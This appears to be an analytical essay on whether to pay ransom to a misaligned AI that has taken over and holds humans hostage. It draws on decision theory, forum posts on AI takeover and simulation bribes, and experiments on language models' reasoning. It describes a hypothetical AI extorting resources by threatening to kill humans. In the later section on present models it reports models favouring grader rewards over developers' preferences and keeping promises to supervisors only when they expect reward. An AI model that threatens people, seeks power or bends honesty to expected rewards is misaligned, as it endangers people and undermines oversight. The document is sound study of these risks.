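# Whether to pay AI threateners that respond to payments but not to policies

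## The hostage problem and the terms needed to follow it

AI safety researchers call an AI system misaligned when it pursues goals that its developers did not intend. The hostage problem begins after a misaligned AI has taken full control from humans. It rules a world where some humans are still alive. Elsewhere, a civilization that built an aligned AI commands vast resources and cares about those humans. The misaligned AI demands some of the resources and threatens to kill the humans if it does not get them. Below, the misaligned AI is the threatener, the humans are the hostages, and the civilization, together with its aligned AI, is the payer.

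The usual reason for refusing to pay is that nobody has a motive to threaten an agent known never to pay, which assumes that threateners consider the target's policy before they act. An AI might take hostages whatever anyone's policy on ransoms, and still let them live if it is paid. Refusing to pay such an AI would get the hostages killed without deterring any threats.

All of this is speculative. No AI has taken over a world, and nobody knows whether a civilization able to pay exists. There seems to be no publication devoted to this exact question. The relevant arguments are scattered across decision theory papers and posts, with their comments, on forums such as LessWrong (a discussion site with a long interest in AI risk). The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt opens one of the more careful posts by warning that his numbers are low-effort guesses.

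### How a payment could reach the AI

Greenblatt (2025), in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, says a misaligned AI might keep humans alive because it cares about them a little or because someone else pays it to. The payment could reach the AI in three ways.

The simplest is a meeting in space. An AI that spreads out from its home planet may eventually meet an alien civilization and trade with it directly. The wait could be long, since the nearest expanding aliens are probably at least 100 million light years away, by one estimate from the same forum debate. But the AI would not have to keep a population alive in the meantime. It could scan people's brains and store the scans until it found a buyer.

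A second approach uses simulations. Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, proposed that if humanity ends up with an aligned superintelligence and a large part of the universe, it should spend a small share of its wealth on simulating societies that are about to build advanced AI. A young AI that has just seized power inside a simulation must be unable to tell it from reality. The simulators would give this AI ten planets in the real universe if it prevents other dangerous AIs from appearing, leaves the humans unharmed, and rewrites its own code so that it will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. It must do this before it becomes clever enough to find out whether its world is real. It could use the planets as it likes, so long as it tortures no sentient being. An AI that fails the test would get, at best, a server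 to run on.

The scheme is meant to protect humans outside the simulations, and it can do so because an AI that has truly taken over cannot rule out being inside one. Matolcsi's example is an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible. By sparing Earth, it loses one planet if its world is real and gets ten if its world is a simulation. Matolcsi does not calculate the break-even point, but his numbers imply that sparing Earth is the better choice when 10p > 1 − p, where p is the AI's probability of being in a simulation, so p must be above one in eleven. He says the figure of ten is made up. He would give the AI only two planets if it preserved a small remnant of humanity, or if it killed everyone and ran them as uploads (digital copies of their minds).

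The remaining route is acausal trade, an exchange between parties who cannot communicate, each acting on its prediction of the other. A civilization might turn some of its matter into paperclips because it predicts that a paperclip-making AI it can never reach will spare its humans if it expects those paperclips to be made. Matolcsi thinks his proposal is basically a more concrete form of acausal trade, with people in the worlds where alignment succeeded paying to save people in the worlds where it failed. He would run actual simulations because some AIs may take seriously the chance of being in one but ignore more abstract reasoning about distant partners.

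Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, commenting on Matolcsi's post, argued that the simulations are unnecessary. A civilization might plan to hide from an AI and then give it two stars if it gave up one for its makers. It could just as well show itself, buy the humans for one star and give the AI the second as a gift. On this view the scheme amounts to selling humans to nearby aliens. Soares also doubted that surviving branches of humanity could supply the stars, since branches similar to a failed one would mostly have failed too. After a private discussion with Matolcsi, he withdrew a supporting argument about whether simulators could pick out AIs that really exist, but he still compared the scheme to a sale.

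These writers mostly have friendly bargains in mind, but the same routes could be used for extortion. An AI that meets a civilization in space can state its demand outright, and an acausal threatener needs only to predict that someone who cares would give in. Greenblatt briefly mentions that an AI might harm humans to carry out a threat, either its own or one that another system pays it to execute, and he expects the result to be worse than death. When a commenter warned against strong commitments to acausal deals, Matolcsi agreed that they could be frightening until someone works out how to handle blackmail, and said that he should not make a blanket promise.

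### What sparing humans costs the AI

Greenblatt thinks an AI with no reason to care about humans would kill them as a by-product of industrial growth, perhaps by boiling the oceans or taking the Earth apart for material. Keeping people physically alive would slow that growth, probably by less than a month and very likely by less than a year. He estimates that the AI would lose well under one billionth of the resources it will eventually control. Keeping people only as uploads might take about one trillionth of those resources, or less.

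Matolcsi reaches a comparable figure from astronomy. He starts from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of how many galaxies become unreachable each year as the universe expands, and allows for rival civilizations that might claim territory first. He concludes that a year's delay would lose the AI at most one hundred-millionth of what it could reach. At that rate, a month's delay would lose it slightly less than a billionth.

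One commenter on Greenblatt's post pointed out that a billionth of the universe might be a whole galaxy, and that an AI with uses for a galaxy will not give it up just because it has others. Greenblatt answered that by slight caring he means being willing to give up that much. If an AI cared less than that, someone would need to compensate it. An AI might also have to give up more than these estimates suggest if it is very impatient, or if several AIs are racing to expand and cannot agree to slow down.

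Matolcsi thinks a successful civilization could quite easily raise one ten-millionth of its resources through voluntary contributions. If that is right, and the payer and the AI control territories of similar size, the payer would be willing to give about a hundred times the resources the AI needs to keep the humans alive. An AI that knew this would have a reason to ask for much more than it needs to do so.

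### Threats, ransoms and policies

*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) considers how an AI might alter its own goals to bargain better. In the paper, a blackmailer is someone who threatens to harm a victim unless the victim hands over resources (the ransom). The blackmail works only if the victim believes that the blackmailer will harm it if it refuses but not if it pays.

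What the threatener would lose by carrying out its threat also matters. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) uses test scenarios that specify this loss along with the threatener, target, demand and threat. Once the target has refused, carrying out the harm usually gains the threatener nothing, so a threatener that weighs its losses may well be bluffing. Whether a hostage-holding AI is making a threat or offering a service depends on the baseline, meaning what would happen to the humans if no payer existed or the AI made no demand.

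A policy is a rule that settles in advance what an agent will do in each situation it might meet. A refusal policy is a rule of never paying threateners. Paying or refusing on a single occasion is an act. A policy can have effects that the act does not, because other agents may respond to the policy long before the occasion for the act arises.

### Two ways of deciding

Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the act with the best causal consequences, given whatever is already fixed. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) summarizes the theory as "Choose the action with the best causal effect." If the threatener already holds the hostages, a CDT agent takes that as given and compares what happens after paying with what happens after refusing.

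Under updateless decision theory (UDT), which grew out of a 2009 post by Wei Dai, an agent follows the policy it would have chosen before learning which situation it was in. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) develops a similar theory of that name (FDT). An FDT agent treats its decision as the output of a procedure that other agents may also be running or predicting. It picks the output that would have the best results everywhere the procedure has an effect, including on others' predictions. Forum writers often group UDT and FDT as logical decision theory (LDT).

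A prisoner's dilemma between an agent and her exact psychological twin shows how causal decision theory (CDT) and functional decision theory (FDT) differ. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000, and if both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. A CDT agent reasons that her choice cannot affect her twin's and that defecting earns her an extra $1,000 either way, so she defects. Her twin reasons identically, and each gets $1,000. An FDT agent reasons that the same procedure produces both choices, so she cooperates, her twin does too, and each gets $1,000,000.

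FDT sometimes recommends paying. Yudkowsky and Soares also discuss Parfit's hitchhiker, in which a traveller is dying in the desert. A driver who detects lies with 99 percent accuracy will take her to the city only if she will pay $1,000 on arrival. Once safe, a CDT agent has nothing to gain by paying. The driver can tell this beforehand and leaves her behind. An FDT agent pays, because whether the driver rescued her depended on whether she would pay.

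### The ordinary argument for refusal

The case for refusing blackmail rests on the same kind of dependence. Yudkowsky and Soares make it with an example called Mechanical Blackmail, which they take from earlier work by Soares and Fallenstein. A blackmailer holds information that incriminates both herself and her target. She has written a program that will publish it, at a cost of $1,000,000 to each of them, unless the target pays $1,000 within 24 hours. She cannot stop the program once it is running. She does not want to incriminate herself, so she starts it only if she predicts that the target will pay, and her predictions are perfect.

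A CDT agent who receives the blackmail letter pays, because the program is already running and losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000. The blackmailer sent the letter because they could foresee this. The same agent would gladly have paid beforehand for a way to bind herself to refuse. An FDT agent doesn't need one, because she considers what follows from each possible output of her decision procedure. If it outputs "pay" on receiving a letter, she gets a letter and loses $1,000. If it outputs "refuse", the blackmailer predicts this and never starts the program, so she refuses and gets no letter.

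Yudkowsky and Soares then let the blackmailer make mistakes. Suppose that with probability 0.09 percent she wrongly predicts that a refuser will pay. A refuser now loses $1,000,000 on 0.09 percent of occasions, or $900 on average, which is still less than the $1,000 that a payer loses every time. The FDT agent goes on refusing, even with a letter in her hand that came by mistake. The balance tips at an error rate of 0.1 percent, and above that FDT recommends paying. (The paper gives 0.011 percent as an example of a rate at which the agent pays. That must be a misprint, probably for 0.11 percent, since 0.011 percent of a million dollars is only $110.)

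That calculation already contains a small version of the hostage problem. When a blackmailer goes ahead by mistake, he does so in spite of the target's policy, and paying would still stop the program. So even within FDT, the advice to refuse depends on how often threats arrive anyway. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* relies on the same condition when it concludes that blackmailers would likely leave alone an AI they believed would never pay. That conclusion requires blackmailers both to hold that belief and to act on it.

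### Four kinds of threatener

Two facts about a threatener matter here: whether the target's policy affects its decision to take hostages, and whether payment affects what it does with them afterwards. Together, these give four cases.

| | Payment changes what happens to the hostages | Payment changes nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **Takes hostages only if the target's policy makes it profitable** | The calculating kidnapper. A refusal policy stops it from taking hostages at all. | The cheat, which takes the money and kills anyway. Refusal removes its motive, and paying buys nothing. |
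| **Takes hostages whatever the target's policy** | **The case at issue.** A refusal policy prevents nothing, and a payment saves the hostages. | The killer with no interest in a deal. Neither policy nor payment helps. |

Threateners in the top row are policy-sensitive and those in the bottom row are policy-insensitive. There is little dispute about the right-hand column, where paying wastes money. The blackmailer in Mechanical Blackmail belongs in the top left, where the ordinary argument for refusal holds. The dispute is over the bottom left, where an AI ignores policies but responds when the ransom arrives. It may ignore policies because it never modelled the payer, or because it took the humans captive for some reason other than ransom. From here on, "policy-insensitive threatener" means one of this kind unless otherwise stated.

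### The numbers of the standard example

Four invented quantities make the comparison easier to follow. The payer values one group of hostages at V = 100. The ransom, R = 10, passes from the payer to the threatener. Taking and holding the hostages costs the threatener k = 4, and carrying out the threat costs it a further c = 1. Greenblatt's figures suggest that an AI's real costs could be far smaller relative to either side's wealth. The example also assumes that a threatener releases the hostages when paid and kills them when refused. Assuming that it kills them is a substantial assumption, because killing costs it 1 and earns it nothing.

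A policy-sensitive threatener takes hostages only from those it expects to pay. If it expects payment, taking hostages earns it 10 − 4 = 6. If it expects refusal, taking hostages and then killing them would leave it at −4 − 1 = −5, which is worse than the 0 it gets by staying at home. Refusers therefore lose nothing, while payers lose 10 each time.

A policy-insensitive threatener takes the hostages whatever the payer's policy is. If the payer refuses, it loses hostages worth 100. Paying costs 10, so it leaves the payer 90 better off, at least if nobody else changes their behaviour as a result. The payer may not be able to tell from the demand whether the threatener is policy-sensitive, since both kinds ask for 10 and hold hostages worth 100.

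## How an AI can react to a payment and still ignore a refusal policy

How an AI responds to a refusal policy depends largely on what it knows when it acts, and so on the order of events. In the hostage problem, the payer first settles on a policy. The AI then takes hostages, or keeps humans it already holds, and makes its demand. The payer pays or refuses, and finally the AI releases the hostages or kills them. No publication seems to solve this game for an AI, so the solutions below are a reconstruction. They use the figures of the standard example, in which the ransom is 10 and the AI loses 4 by taking hostages and 1 by killing them.

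### Four versions of the game

Suppose for now, as the standard example does, that the AI always releases the hostages if it is paid, gaining 6, and always kills them if it isn't, losing 5. If the AI thinks payment has probability q, its expected payoff is 6q − 5(1 − q), or 11q − 5, which is positive when q is above 5/11, about 45 percent. A CDT agent calculates this the same way as other agents. The versions differ in how much q depends on the payer's actual policy.

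In the simplest version, the AI sees a civilization's policy before it acts. It takes hostages from a civilization that it knows will pay and leaves a known refuser alone. CDT gives it no reason to disregard the policy, which is a fact about the world like any other. A payer that understands this does best to switch to refusing.

An AI that cannot see the policy may still be able to predict it. Suppose it expects certain civilizations to refuse, and 95 percent of them do. Taking hostages from one of these civilizations would lose the AI 4.45 on average, so it takes none. Under CDT, an agent can use predictions of what others will do, but it cannot treat its own choice as influencing things that the choice cannot cause. The blackmailer in Yudkowsky and Soares's Mechanical Blackmail, who starts her program only against people she expects to pay, could be an ordinary CDT agent. But if the AI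 mistakes refusers for payers more than one time in ten, a refuser loses more on average than the 10 that a payer hands over.

Now suppose the AI can neither see nor predict a civilization's policy and has only a general guess about how many civilizations pay. If it guesses 60 percent, it expects to gain 1.6 and takes hostages from refusers and payers alike. If it guesses 30 percent, it expects to lose 1.7 and takes none. Either way, a payer can't affect the AI's decision by changing its policy, although the AI will notice later whether a ransom has arrived.

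In the remaining version, the AI already holds the humans when it learns about the payer. It has spent the 4 and cannot recover it. If the AI must kill the humans when its demand is refused, the expected value of making the demand is now 10q − (1 − q) = 11q − 1, which is positive whenever q is above 1/11, about 9 percent. The policy comes too late to prevent the hostage-taking, and it prevents the demand only if the AI is more than about 91 percent sure of a refusal. The baseline determines what happens to the humans if the AI makes no demand.

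| What the AI knows | If the payer's policy is to pay | If the payer's policy is to refuse | Effect of a refusal policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| It sees the policy first | Takes hostages and gains 6 | Stays at home | Prevents the hostage-taking |
| It predicts the policy reliably | Nearly always takes hostages | Nearly always stays at home | Prevents most hostage-taking |
| It can neither see nor predict the policy | Takes hostages if its guess is above 5/11 | Does the same | None |
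| It learns the policy when it already holds the hostages | Makes the demand and gains 10 | Makes the demand unless it is about 91 percent sure of refusal | Too late for the hostage-taking, may prevent the demand |

CDT agents therefore ignore only some policies, namely those they cannot find out about and those they learn about after making the decision the payer hoped to influence.

### Routes to insensitivity

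Lack of information is probably the easiest explanation to imagine. An AI that has just taken over one planet may never have heard of a payer 100 million light years away. It might learn of the payer only when a message arrives offering resources. A refusal policy could not have influenced the AI before then, but the AI can still accept the offer.

An AI may also have kept humans for some other reason and learned much later that somebody would pay for them. Greenblatt suggests in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* that sparing people could help an AI keep human allies during a transitional period. After that period, the AI would have a population it no longer needed. If it then met a civilization that cared about these people, it could demand payment for them even though it had not planned to ransom them.

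Training might give an AI fixed habits, such as making demands whenever it holds something others want and keeping its side of a bargain once they pay. These habits could have earned high rewards in training if most other parties gave in. The AI might then keep making demands of a party that never gives in, even though those demands lose it resources. It would still release hostages if paid, because keeping its side of a bargain is also one of its habits.

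Another AI might deliberately rewrite its own code so that it will take hostages whatever it later learns about anyone's policy. After the rewrite it ignores policies, but it may have made the change because it expected somebody to pay. Whether it counts as policy-insensitive therefore depends on whether we consider it before or after the rewrite.

Finally, the AI may know the policy and not believe it. Baumann's *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that potential victims want to look unyielding whatever they intend to do, so an announcement is weak evidence. A victim can strengthen it by ensuring that it would lose something by giving in. Baumann's example is the United States, which has a public policy of never meeting terrorists' ransom demands and would lose credibility by paying. In the standard example, an AI that knows the payer values the hostages at 100 and could have them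 for 10 has good reason to doubt a promise to refuse. If it puts the chance of payment above 5/11 despite the promise, it takes the hostages. But an AI of this kind could learn, lowering its estimate after each refusal and raising it after each payment, so over many encounters it would behave like a policy-sensitive threatener.

### Whether the AI would carry out its threat

The calculations so far assumed that the AI kills the hostages if the payer refuses, but a pure CDT agent often would not. *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968), a 1959 lecture that the RAND Corporation later reprinted, describes a game in which the victim resists or complies and the threatener then accepts the result or punishes the victim. Ellsberg observed that threats are usually implausible because carrying them out leaves the threatener worse off and is therefore irrational.

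In Baumann's example, Alice and Bob have $10,000 each. Alice has a button that would destroy all of Bob's money at a cost to her of $500, and she says she will press it unless he sends her $1,000. If Bob refuses, Alice can press the button and have $9,500 or leave it alone and have $10,000, so a CDT agent leaves it alone. Baumann concludes that pure CDT agents may be unable to commit to their threats, and that their victims might simply ignore the threats.

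By the same reasoning, the hostage-taker in the standard example fails. After a refusal, killing the hostages would lower its payoff by 1 and releasing them would not lower it at all, so it releases them. A payer that foresees this refuses to pay, even if the payer is also a CDT agent and has no policy. An AI that foresees the refusal never takes the hostages.

A CDT AI therefore needs some further reason to kill. It may have other victims, and according to Baumann, carrying out a threat makes a threatener's later threats more believable, while backing down makes them less so. If the AI holds several groups of hostages, killing one group at a cost of 1 is worthwhile when it raises the total ransom the AI expects for the rest by more than 1. Raising the chance of payment for one other group by a little over ten percentage points would be enough.

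Sparing the humans may also take more of the AI's resources than killing them, for instance because they are in the way of its industrial growth. If its demand is refused, the AI then has its own reason to kill them, which makes the killing believable but also makes the demand look less like a threat.

Ellsberg lists four ways to make a threat plausible when carrying it out would hurt the threatener. The threatener can bind himself irrevocably, stake something he would lose by backing down, make the victim unsure what would be rational, or appear to be irrational. Ellsberg adds that some threateners, such as Hitler, really are irrational. An AI could bind itself with an automatic system like the program in Mechanical Blackmail, or its training might have left it vengeful. An updateless AI would need no such device, because it would kill after a refusal if a policy of doing so gained it more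 than it lost. But Baumann notes that such an agent might see its decision to extort as linked to the decisions of others who could extort from it, which would give it a reason not to extort.

The payer can make killing the hostages worse for the AI by threatening to retaliate. In Baumann's example, Bob might have a button that destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his. If he is certain to press it whenever she presses hers, her button in effect costs her $2,500 and does $11,000 of damage. With the hostage figures, retaliation that took a further 9 from the AI would raise its loss from killing from 1 to 10. An AI that already held hostages would then need to think payment at least 50 percent likely, instead of 9 percent, before making a threat it was bound to carry out. Retaliation has the same weakness as the original threat, though, because a CDT payer gains nothing by retaliating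 once the hostages are dead.

### Whether the AI would keep its promise

Promises to release hostages raise the same problem. Once a pure CDT agent has the ransom, nothing it does to the hostages can affect that ransom, so it kills or releases them depending only on which is better for it from then on. A single payment in advance therefore doesn't change what such an AI does with the hostages. It is in the same position as the CDT traveller in Parfit's hitchhiker.

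So the threatener in the hostage problem, which ignores policies but responds to payment, cannot simply be a CDT agent that receives one ransom in advance. Something must make it release the humans after it is paid. It may want later payers to trust it, or it may have a trained habit of keeping bargains. Receiving the resources may also change what it wants to do with the humans. For example, an AI that was going to take the Earth apart for material might leave it alone once it had a better supply.

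Otherwise, the payer has to provide the connection by handing over the resources only after the hostages are safe. A CDT AI will release them if it expects to be paid afterwards, but it then has to trust the payer, and a CDT payer would gain nothing by paying once it had the hostages back. An FDT payer would pay, for the same reason that an FDT traveller pays the driver.

Paying in stages reduces how much trust each side needs. There seems to be no literature on staged payments to a hostage-holding AI, so this calculation is also a reconstruction. Suppose the hostages are divided into ten groups, each worth 10 to the payer, and the ransom into ten instalments of 1. The payer hands over one instalment at a time, and the AI releases a group after each. Suppose releasing a group costs the AI 0.2. If it keeps an instalment without releasing anyone, it saves 0.2, but the payer stops paying and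 the AI loses a profit of 0.8 on every group still to come. The AI therefore does better by releasing the group as long as at least one more exchange will follow. If the AI intends to take the money and kill everyone, the payer finds out after losing 1 instead of 10.

But the AI loses nothing by cheating on the last group, so a payer that sees this will not pay for it. The AI then loses nothing by cheating on the ninth group either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier group, back to the first. The arrangement is more stable if neither side knows which instalment will be the last. If each instalment leads to another with probability w, an honest AI can expect 0.8w/(1 − w) from later sales. When w is above one in five, this is more than the 0.2 it could save by cheating. A rent for every year that the humans stay alive would work this way, since it has no natural end.

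Instalments also limit the damage from repeated demands. Suppose the hostages are worth 100 to a CDT payer, which hands over 10 for all of them at once, and the AI keeps them and asks for another 10. The payer pays again because 10 is still less than 100. After ten rounds it has spent the full 100. With instalments, it can stop after the first broken promise, if it can hold itself to that rule. However, the payer cannot learn from instalments whether the threatener is policy-sensitive, because both kinds release hostages when paid.

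### Payments in other branches and rewards in simulations

A CDT AI can respond to a payment only if it thinks its own actions help cause the payment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains that the link must be causal and not merely evidential. If a civilization in another branch of history makes paperclips as an acausal payment, those paperclips don't meet this condition. An AI in this branch might value them, but it expects the same number whether it spares its humans or kills them, so it sees sparing them as a pure loss.

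A reward from simulators, such as the planets in Matolcsi's proposal, is different because the AI would cause it by sparing the humans, so a CDT agent can weigh it like any other uncertain reward. Greenblatt describes simulations as a way to trade with "decision theory naive AIs", meaning AIs that would not accept an acausal bargain as such. He adds that the AI has to care about at least one of these mechanisms, which he thinks is not obvious, and that some worthwhile trades might still not happen. For instance, an AI that cared only about its immediate surroundings would not value planets outside the simulation.

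There is some tension between responding to rewards expected from simulators and ignoring refusal policies. To expect such a reward, an AI needs a view of who the simulators might be and what they would pay for, and it can then ask whether they would also pay a ransom. An AI that ignores refusal policies because it has never imagined a payer will not have imagined the simulators either. The combination is more plausible in an AI that was already holding humans hostage when it began to think about simulations, or in one that takes hostages out of habit.

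### How present models reason

Experiments on current language models bear on these questions only indirectly. They mostly use problems like Newcomb's problem, in which an agent may take an opaque box alone or take it together with a second box that holds $1,000. A near-perfect predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. CDT recommends taking both boxes, because the contents are already fixed. Evidential decision theory (EDT), which favours the act that is the best evidence of a good outcome, recommends taking only the opaque box, and so does FDT. For the hostage problem, a model's answer matters mainly as a clue to whether it would carry out costly threats, keep promises after payment and respond to payments in other branches. A model that takes both boxes could still respect a refusal policy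 it could see.

The main test is DTBench, which Epoch AI describes as 537 handcrafted multiple-choice questions, most of them written by the decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld. Of these, 407 have objectively correct answers, such as questions about what CDT would recommend in a given case. Random guessing scores 40 percent on those 407. The other 130 ask what the model itself thinks an agent should do.

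Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one model, reports that recent Anthropic models with a better understanding of decision theory also agreed more often with EDT on these questions. Both understanding and agreement with EDT increased when a model used more computation on its answers. In 102 transcripts, Mythos 5 explicitly worked out what FDT or a related theory would recommend. In 90 of them, it concluded that FDT and EDT agreed, and it always gave their shared answer. In the other 12, it concluded that FDT agreed with CDT and not EDT, and it followed FDT in 10. Anthropic suggests that the models may be moving towards FDT rather than EDT, since the two theories agree on most of the questions.

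One of the 12 is a blackmail problem. A perfect predictor sends an agent a letter about a possible scandal that would cost $150 million. It sends the letter only if either there is no scandal and the agent will pay $100 million, or there is a scandal and the agent will not pay. Under EDT, the agent should pay, since paying is evidence that there is no scandal. Under CDT and FDT, it should refuse, because the payment cannot prevent anything. Mythos 5 refused, but it recognized the problem, named the paper it came from and wrote down the "expected answer", so it may have been recalling the literature. The payment also differs from a ransom, which changes what happens to the hostages.

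Emery Cooper manually checked the answers of Opus 4.7, an earlier Anthropic model. Cooper set aside 16 answers to questions that also measured something else, and sorted 17 others that did not fully agree with EDT. For 13 of the 17, Cooper thought EDT and FDT gave the same answer, so Opus 4.7 had departed from both.

Training can push a model the other way. Anthropic mentions an argument that reinforcement learning (RL) may favour CDT, because many RL algorithms select actions that cause high reward. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* describes a direct test on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6. The experimenters trained Kimi on 32 prompts that put it in a prisoner's dilemma with a copy of itself. In one prompt, two market stallholders choose whether to hold their price (cooperate) or cut it (defect). Kimi answered each prompt 16 times, and the experimenters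 graded every answer by how well it did on average against the other 15. Under this scheme, a cooperating answer can never outscore a defecting one in the same group. Training therefore strengthened defection along with the causal reasoning that led to it.

The effect spread to abstract questions. After 70 training steps, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to call CDT the correct theory, over 1,000 samples. On DTBench's 130 questions about attitudes, 24 answers moved from EDT to CDT and 2 moved the other way. Kimi agreed that cooperating with one's twin is irrational in 18 of 20 attempts after training, up from none of 20 before. For comparison, Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each preferred FDT in all 100 samples. The experimenters simplified the set-up to make the effect easy to observe, and they have no good estimate of its size in ordinary training. Still, the result makes it more plausible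 that a fixed disposition could make an AI insensitive to a refusal policy, since training on one narrow game changed how Kimi reasoned elsewhere.

A model's stated opinions may not match its behaviour. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in a prisoner's dilemma, telling them how similar the other player was to them on a scale from 0 to 100 percent and sampling each decision ten times. Six models always defected at 0 percent, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80 percent, and always cooperated at 100 percent. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level. Even at 100 percent similarity, it tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker it could not control, as a CDT agent would see a partner in another branch. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80 percent similarity, in 70 percent of samples, then stopped cooperating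 altogether as similarity rose further. GPT-4o mixed the two actions at every level.

Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 and Qwen 3.5 27B cooperated when they were told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. The Gemini and Claude models also responded to scores that were purely random. If a future threatener resembled these models, its response to a refusal policy might depend as much on how the payer presented the policy as on whether the payer would keep to it.

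A hostage-holding AI might also act on rewards that it only expects. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied how far models follow their beliefs about what a grader rewards. They trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. One set implied that graders reward a certain coding style while another authority, such as the developer, prefers the opposite. The other set reversed these preferences. The difference in how often the two copies used the style shows how strongly the model favors the grader's preference over the other authority's. This difference tended to grow from early to late checkpoints in a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. It was 86 percentage points in a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to exploit flaws in its grading, compared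 with 33 in the unmodified model.

Whether the late o3 checkpoint kept its promises also depended on what it thought the grader wanted. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but could then finish its task only by using it. The late checkpoint's honesty depended much more on its beliefs about the grader than the early checkpoint's did. A threatener with this disposition might release hostages after payment only if it expected to be rewarded for it.

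The payer in the hostage problem may be in another galaxy or outside the simulation, much farther from the AI than the graders in these experiments. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* suggests that AIs whose main aim is something like reward or continued deployment would often take few resources to satisfy, and might respond to remote incentives from people with no access to the project that runs them. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* speculates that some of them might help a takeover because they expect future AIs to reward them for it. Researchers could test this by adapting the method of Højmark and colleagues, using documents that describe rewards from a distant civilization instead of a grader.

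## The case for paying

Two arguments support paying an AI that would make threats whatever the policy on paying. The first is that a policy of refusing to pay would prevent none of its threats. The second is that the decision should depend only on what can still happen to the hostages. Both arguments support paying this AI, but only the second supports paying AIs that a refusal policy would have deterred.

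### Refusal without deterrence

A refusal policy means letting hostages die whenever someone takes them despite the policy. This is justified by the hostage-taking the policy prevents, but against a policy-insensitive threatener it prevents none. In the standard example, a refuser therefore loses 100 where a payer loses 10.

The same comparison shows how much deterrence a refusal policy needs. If a payer would face n hostage-takings under a policy of paying and m under a policy of refusing, refusing is better only when 100m < 10n, so the refusal policy has to prevent more than nine hostage-takings in ten.

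A UDT agent that expected to meet only policy-insensitive threateners would choose a policy of paying. FDT gives the same answer in Yudkowsky and Soares's Mechanical Blackmail if the blackmailer starts her program against everyone without predicting who would pay. Nobody seems to have published this derivation for a hostage-holding AI, but it requires only their method.

Under both theories, the payer chooses a response for each situation, so a payer that could tell threateners apart might pay those that don't respond to policies and refuse the others.

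### Boulders and charging animals

Some defenders of refusal accept the principle behind this argument. In a LessWrong discussion of threats, the original poster recommended treating a stone with "Threat" written on it like any other threatener, even if its behaviour seems not to depend on the response. The poster argued that agents who do this will have far fewer stones thrown at them. A commenter objected that a driver will swerve to avoid a boulder rolling towards the car, or a charging animal that is too stupid to model anyone's thoughts.

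The writer agreed, replying that UDT and FDT agents swerve by default, as long as swerving has no connection with this boulder or others coming the driver's way. To the extent that swerving brings more boulders, they do not swerve. The writer also doubted that steering around a natural boulder counts as giving in. Boulders that somebody sends in the hope that drivers will swerve are different, and they are central to the case for refusing.

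A policy-insensitive AI is like the natural boulder in that the payer's willingness to pay did not create the threat. But the boulder gains nothing when the driver swerves, while a ransom makes the AI stronger and may lead it to threaten again, like food thrown to the charging animal.

The agreement in this discussion was informal. The commenter asked whether anyone could formalize LDT well enough to derive its recommendations mathematically, and another participant recalled Yudkowsky calling this an open problem. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal and recommended major revisions, makes a similar complaint in *On Functional Decision Theory*. FDT requires an agent to suppose that a mathematical function had a different output, but he points out that Yudkowsky and Soares do not explain how to work out what else would then be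 different. This gap matters less for a policy-insensitive AI than for most threateners. The AI's decision to take hostages does not depend on the payer's decision procedure, so a different output would change only whether the payer pays and what the AI does next.

### Deciding after the hostage-taking

Schwarz would pay for a simpler reason. He imagines someone who can pay a blackmailer $1, once, to keep secret an indiscretion that would ruin them. He thinks they should obviously pay. FDT tells them to refuse, because people who refuse are less likely to be blackmailed. Schwarz finds this irrelevant to someone who has already received a demand, because "not being blackmailed isn't on the table."

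He adds two assumptions. The blackmailer predicts victims' reactions extremely reliably but not infallibly, so even a follower of FDT might receive a demand. The victim is also certain never to face a similar situation again, so paying cannot act as a signal to future blackmailers.

A payer whose people are already captive is in much the same position. It can no longer prevent the hostage-taking. It will lose 10 if it pays and 100 if it refuses, so on Schwarz's view it should pay.

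One defence of refusing to pay does not apply to a policy-insensitive AI, because such an AI does not predict its victims by imagining them in detail before taking hostages. A comment on Schwarz's post quotes this defence of FDT. It holds that a blackmailer who predicts people this way creates a hypothetical victim, and that the reader of the blackmail letter might be that hypothetical person. Refusing would then help to keep the real person from being blackmailed. Schwarz replied that he is sure he is the real version of himself and that nothing he does could make him merely hypothetical.

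Anthony DiGiovanni, who also writes on decision theory, gives a more general reason for ignoring hypothetical cases. In the comments on Matolcsi's *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, he says that he intrinsically cares only about the real world. He thinks people usually justify acting as if they cared about nonexistent worlds by appealing to norms that require choices at different times to fit together, and he sees no independent motivation for these norms. DiGiovanni was not discussing ransoms, but his view implies that once the payer knows the AI has taken hostages, worlds where a refusal policy stopped it from doing so count for nothing.

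Another commenter found this position puzzling because, if there is only one real world, the earlier self wants to bind a later self who knows more about it. DiGiovanni answered with the example of Parfit's hitchhiker, who has a reason to commit to paying while she is in the desert but has different incentives once she knows she is safe.

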